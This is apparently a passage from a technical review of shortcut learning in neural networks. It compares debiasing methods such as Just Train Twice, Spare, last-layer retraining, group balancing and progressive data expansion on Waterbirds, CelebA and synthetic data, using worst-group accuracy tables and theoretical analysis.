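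Training examples are not fresh and independent either. The small models of Chan and colleagues were trained on their data twice, and words within a document depend on each other. A model can learn about a country from many related sentences, so the number of tokens overstates how much independent evidence it has.

The theorem also covers only two-layer networks, in which the core feature can start growing as soon as training begins. To compare two countries by area, a language model first has to learn their areas and then learn to use them. It might therefore learn the correct rule late even without a shortcut. An experiment could separate this delay from one caused by the shortcut by teaching a model the areas first, then training it on comparisons with and without a frequency cue.

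## Debiasing methods as tests of the mechanism

A debiasing method changes training to reduce reliance on a shortcut. Each method is based on an assumption about how the network learns the two features, so its success or failure is evidence about that assumption. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent. Figures before the slash come from a comparison by Yang and colleagues, and figures after it come from one by Deng and colleagues.

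| Method | What it changes | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | nothing | 62.6 / 70.0 | 47.7 / 45.0 |
| Just Train Twice | repeats images that an early network got wrong | 83.1 / 86.7 | 81.5 / 81.1 |
| Spare | samples small clusters of early outputs more often | 91.6 / – | 90.3 / – |
| Last-layer retraining | refits the final layer on balanced training images | 90.4 / 90.2 | 80.1 / 80.7 |
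| Group balancing | makes all groups equally common | 86.3 / 86.9 | 85.0 / 86.1 |
| Group DRO | gives more weight to the group with the highest loss | 89.9 / 86.7 | 88.9 / 86.3 |
| Progressive data expansion | starts with balanced data and adds the rest slowly | – / 90.3 | – / 91.0 |

Standard training's results on Waterbirds differ by seven points between the two comparisons, so gaps of a few points between methods mean little. The methods rest on different assumptions, yet each gains at least 16 points, so a large gain doesn't show that a method's assumption is correct.

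### Detecting the minority group early

Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2021, assumes that the network relies almost entirely on the shortcut early in training. It trains a network for a few epochs, adds extra copies of the training examples that this network misclassifies, and trains a second network on the enlarged dataset.

Spare, the method of Yang and colleagues, assumes only that the network's early outputs differ between the majority and minority groups. Their theorem about early training supports this assumption, which is weaker than requiring the minority examples to be misclassified early on. Spare trains for one or two epochs, clusters the outputs within each class and draws training batches in which examples from small clusters appear more often.

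Yang and colleagues tested detection on Restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad classes and in which green leaves are a natural shortcut for insects. Spare found 92.8% of the minority images, and JTT found 82.6%. The network started from random weights, and the clusters were visible at epoch 8, later than in pretrained networks.

Finding the minority group more accurately explains only part of Spare's advantage over JTT. When Yang and colleagues combined Spare's groups with JTT's way of repeating examples, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.2%, compared with 83.1% for JTT and 91.6% for Spare. More of the gain came from how Spare samples the examples than from how it finds them. Balancing with the true group labels gave only 86.3%, less than Spare achieved with inferred groups. Spare's result still confirms that early outputs contain information about the groups.

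Timing also matters when there are several shortcuts. UrbanCars is a set of car images in which both the background and a nearby object correlate with the label. With JTT's checkpoint at epoch 1, accuracy fell by 8.1 points when the background was misleading and by 13.3 points when the object was. With the checkpoint at epoch 2, the drops were 23.3 and 5.3 points. The network may have learned the two shortcuts at different times, and so misclassified different minority examples at each epoch.

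### When the early checkpoint becomes useful

LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that JTT must train for at least as long as their first phase before saving its checkpoint. Until the shortcut weights dominate, the network's mistakes may have little to do with the minority group. For their main simulation, the growth equations predict that this phase ends at about step 75.

The Jaccard score, which measures the overlap between the detected and true minority groups, shows why an early checkpoint works so poorly. It is the number of examples in both groups divided by the number in at least one of them, so perfect detection scores 1. Suppose a network has learned nothing about the core feature and follows the shortcut except in a fraction e of examples. It then misclassifies a fraction e of the majority group and 1 − e of the minority group, which gives

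J = λ(1 − e) / [λ + (1 − λ)e]

A network that guesses at random has e = ½ and scores only 0.09 at λ = 0.1. The score reaches 0.5 when e falls to λ/(1 + λ), so the network must follow the shortcut in 91% of examples at λ = 0.1 and in 99% at λ = 0.01. These rates are high because the majority group is so large that even a low error rate there adds many wrongly detected examples.

The proof guarantees that the network follows the shortcut by the end of the first phase. It doesn't rule out this happening sooner, so the lower bound is a reasonable inference from the theory rather than part of the theorem. The proof also leaves the constant in the phase length unknown, so users cannot work out from it which epoch to choose.

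The checkpoint can also be saved too late, because the minority mistakes disappear once the network learns the core feature. The idealised catch-up formula predicts that this happens at about step 620 for λ = 0.1, which leaves a wide window for saving the checkpoint. With a fixed training set, the window can close earlier, because JTT collects mistakes from the same images the network is fitting and the network may memorise them. Measuring the Jaccard score throughout a run on XOR data would test when the window opens and closes.

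### Failures on staircase and Domino data

Qiu and colleagues measured the Jaccard score of JTT and Spare after every epoch. Both methods detected the minority group well on parities and similar data, where the shortcut is much easier than the core feature. They did badly on two harder datasets:

- staircases with a shortcut of degree 10 and a core feature of degree 14, with 60,000 examples and λ = 0.1;
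- the Domino images of cats and dogs, with trucks and cars as the shortcut and λ = 0.05.

On these datasets, the highest Jaccard score at any epoch was below 0.5. When Qiu and colleagues trained a second network using the best groups found at any epoch, its worst-group accuracy was 42% on the staircases and 53% on the Domino images, which they report as no improvement. Bad timing can't explain this failure, because the groups came from the best epoch. Users could not normally choose that epoch, since doing so requires the true group labels.

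We should expect low scores if the network learns parts of both features together. Suppose that at λ = 0.1 it classifies 95% of the majority group and 40% of the minority group correctly. The Jaccard score is then 0.41, because the network has partly learned the core feature, so many minority examples are missing from its errors.

But poor detection may not fully explain why the second network does so badly. In this example, giving the mistakes ten times as much weight would still raise the effective λ from 0.1 to about 0.33. At that value, the calculation for squared loss predicts that the shortcut slows the core feature by a factor of only 1.1.

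Another possible reason is that the mistakes are not typical examples. A network that has learned the first coordinate of the core staircase will tend to be wrong where that coordinate disagrees with the label. The coordinate agrees with the label in about 60 of every 100 examples. If the network gets 10 of those 100 wrong and, in the extreme case, the coordinate disagrees with the label in all 10, giving them ten times the weight reduces the weighted agreement to 32%. The second network then loses the easy first step towards the core feature. Measuring how often each core coordinate agrees with the label in the reweighted data would test this explanation.

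These failures contradict the assumption that training always has a stage in which the network has learned only the shortcut, but they are consistent with the XOR theorem, since XOR has no easier part that the network could learn early.

### Retraining the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) proposed Deep Feature Reweighting, which trains a network as usual, then freezes everything except the final layer and refits that layer on data with balanced groups. The method assumes that the hidden layers already represent the core feature but the final layer gives the shortcut too much weight. According to Qiu and colleagues, this paper and *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) found that standard training learns the core feature internally unless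 the spurious correlation is perfect.

Separate subnetworks would explain why refitting works. As in the earlier calculation for Boolean networks, let the core and shortcut subnetworks contribute γ_c and γ_s, so that minority examples have margin γ_c − γ_s. With the value of γ_s that minimises the logistic loss on the training data, this margin stays negative until γ_c exceeds

½ · ln((2 − 3λ)/λ)

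which is 1.4 at λ = 0.1 and 2.6 at λ = 0.01. On balanced data, the best γ_s is zero, so the minority margin becomes γ_c. In this idealised case, refitting the last layer could raise worst-group accuracy from 0 to 100% without changing any hidden weights. It should help most while γ_c is still small, and Qiu and colleagues did find the largest gains early in training.

They also compared the average last-layer weights of core and shortcut neurons in their Boolean networks.

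| Last layer | Parity: core | Parity: shortcut | Staircase: core | Staircase: shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before refitting | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.38 | 0.77 |
| Refitted on the original data | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Refitted on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

Refitting the last layer on balanced data almost removes the shortcut neurons from the output, as the subnetwork account predicts. Refitting it on the original data also reduces these neurons' relative weight, even though λ doesn't change. Qiu and colleagues report that refitting on the original data with a strong weight penalty makes networks considerably more robust. Part of the benefit of last-layer retraining may therefore come from this penalty rather than from balanced data.

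The success of last-layer retraining doesn't show that separate subnetworks learn the core feature and the shortcut, because retraining needs only some weighted sum of neurons that isolates the core feature. Suppose one neuron outputs c + s and another outputs c − s, where c is the core feature and s is the shortcut. Neither neuron specialises, but a last layer that adds their outputs gets 2c, which doesn't depend on the shortcut. The weight measurements are more direct evidence of specialisation, but they come from small Boolean networks.

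Pretraining could also explain the success on photographs, since a pretrained network can already recognise birds before it trains on Waterbirds. The gain on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that the core feature catches up after the network has learned the shortcut.

If the core feature is missing from the hidden layers, refitting the last layer can't supply it. Refitting partly fails in this way on the harder datasets of Qiu and colleagues. The table gives core correlations on balanced data.

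| Dataset | Before refitting | Last layer refitted on balanced data | Whole network trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Domino | 0.375 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

On the staircases, refitting the final layer closes 30% of the gap to a network trained on balanced data, and on the Domino images it closes 54%. These shares roughly estimate how much of the harm comes from that layer. The remaining gap suggests that the hidden layers learned the core feature less well, as they would if the shortcut had slowed that learning. However, a balanced training set of the same size would contain five to ten times as many minority examples, which could improve the features in other ways.

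The data used for refitting also matters. In figures that Deng and colleagues collected, using validation data instead of training data raised worst-group accuracy from 80.7% to 88.3% on CelebA and from 58.0% to 70.1% on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Standard training reached 58.2% on CivilComments. The hidden layers therefore contained useful information that refitting on the training data did not use. Memorisation could explain the difference, because a network that has memorised its minority training examples can classify them correctly without using the core feature. The validation sets may also have supplied more minority examples.

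The XOR theory suggests a cleaner test, which is to refit the last layer of a small network at two checkpoints from the same run. At the end of the second phase, the core weights are still close to their starting size, so refitting should do little for the minority group. Later, after some neurons have learned XOR, it should help a great deal.

### Balancing the groups

Group balancing raises λ, usually by discarding majority examples or sampling minority examples more often. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theory predicts that the network will then learn the shortcut more slowly at first. The shortcut's early growth rate is proportional to ½ − λ, so raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 should halve it. The same increase should also reduce the later suppression of the core feature. After the network has learned the shortcut, the core gradient should be 84% of its original size instead of 36%. At λ = ½, the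 shortcut's early growth and the suppression of the core feature should both disappear.

The final accuracies are consistent with this. On Waterbirds, Deng and colleagues trained on equal numbers of images from all four combinations of bird and background. The smallest combination has 56 images, so the balanced set has only 224, less than 5% of the original. Worst-group accuracy was still 86.9%, compared with 70.0% for standard training on all the images.

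Balancing the classes instead of the groups is a useful control. Mismatched backgrounds are about equally common for both kinds of bird, so balancing the classes leaves λ at 0.05, and the theory predicts no improvement through λ. Yang and colleagues measured 62.8% with class balancing and 62.6% without it, so on this dataset the gain from group balancing doesn't come from correcting the class sizes. Qiu and colleagues cite evidence that class balancing does about as well as more elaborate methods on some real datasets, so this control matters when interpreting gains elsewhere.

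These results don't confirm the growth laws, because other accounts, such as the linear theory of memorisation, predict the same gains. To distinguish the accounts, one would have to measure whether the shortcut grows more slowly as λ rises, ideally with fresh examples that the network cannot memorise.

Group DRO, the method from the original Waterbirds paper, is sensitive to training settings. Deng and colleagues obtained 86.7% with a learning rate of 0.00001 but only 77.3% with 0.01. They suggest that with fast training, the network fits the small groups before it has seen most of the majority group, and majority examples then supply most of the gradient. This would be another way for the shortcut to return after a balanced start. But the faster runs also used a much smaller weight penalty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate.

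### Starting with balanced data

Deng and colleagues derived a method called progressive data expansion from their growth law. It first trains the network on a balanced subset, then gradually adds the remaining examples, most of which belong to the majority group. In their model, the shortcut doesn't grow on balanced data, so the core feature can grow first. Once the core feature gives the majority examples large margins, adding more of them should provide little gradient for learning the shortcut.

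Most of the improvement comes from the balanced start. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.0% after this stage and 90.3% at the end. It rose from 87.8% to 91.0% on CelebA and from 67.7% to 71.5% on CivilComments. The later gains show that a network can use the unbalanced data without losing what it has learned. However, the method returns the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, so accuracy may have declined later in training without affecting the final figures.

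Deng and colleagues attribute the lasting benefit to momentum, a running average of past gradients that the optimiser adds to each update. They tested this on synthetic data with λ = 0.02, where standard training had a worst-group accuracy of zero.

| How the remaining data are added | Momentum kept | Momentum reset |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| Gradually | 93.0% | 92.5% |

Adding the data gradually made far more difference than keeping the momentum. Momentum also fades quickly. With a typical coefficient of 0.9, a gradient's influence on the running average falls to about 0.5% of its initial value after 50 steps. The larger core weights from the balanced stage last much longer and could explain the benefit without momentum. On Waterbirds, however, resetting the optimiser made accuracy fall quickly, so momentum may matter more there.

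The lower learning rate in the second stage may also help. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.01 reduced final worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 90.3% to 85.4%, slightly below what the balanced stage alone achieved. At a low rate, the network may keep the core feature partly because its weights change too little for it to learn the shortcut.

### Selecting examples by their core difficulty

In June 2026, Fazla and Hashemi proposed a method for selecting a small training set without group labels. It assumes that ordinary measures of an example's difficulty mostly reflect the shortcut. They found that removing the background from Waterbirds images changed one such measure considerably, so a common bird can look difficult only because of its background.

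One method scores the difficulty of an example's shortcut separately from the difficulty of its core feature. It first trains a model to rely on the shortcut by giving more weight, after each epoch, to the examples with the lowest loss, which are mostly majority examples. It then freezes this model and trains a second one, adding the logarithm of the first model's predicted probabilities to the second model's outputs. The loss that each model accumulates on an example serves as a measure of memorisation. The first model's loss gives the score for the shortcut, and the second model's loss gives the score for the core feature. The method uses these scores to choose examples for training an ordinary network.

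The second model's training closely resembles the stage of the theory in which the network has already learned the shortcut. Suppose λ = 0.1 and the first model gives 90% probability to the class that the background suggests. At the start, the error on each example is 0.1 in the majority group and 0.9 in the minority group. Weighted by group size, both come to 0.09, so their pushes on the shortcut cancel. Their pushes on the core feature add up to 0.18, which is 36% of the 0.5 it would receive without the first model. A shortcut learned within a single network causes the same reduction.

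The cancellation depends on the first model's confidence. If that model gave 99% probability to the class suggested by the background, the minority group's push would be 11 times as large as the majority group's, and the second model would learn to predict against the background. Giving more weight to easy examples makes such overconfidence more likely, so the core scores could still depend on the background.

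Fazla and Hashemi report that training on 10% of the Waterbirds training set gives worst-group accuracy 11.33% higher than standard training. This subset has about 480 images, enough to include all 240 minority images and an equal number from the majority group. The gain could therefore come from a higher λ, even if the core scores add nothing. Comparing training on the selected images with training on random sets of the same size and group composition would test whether the core scores contribute to the gain.
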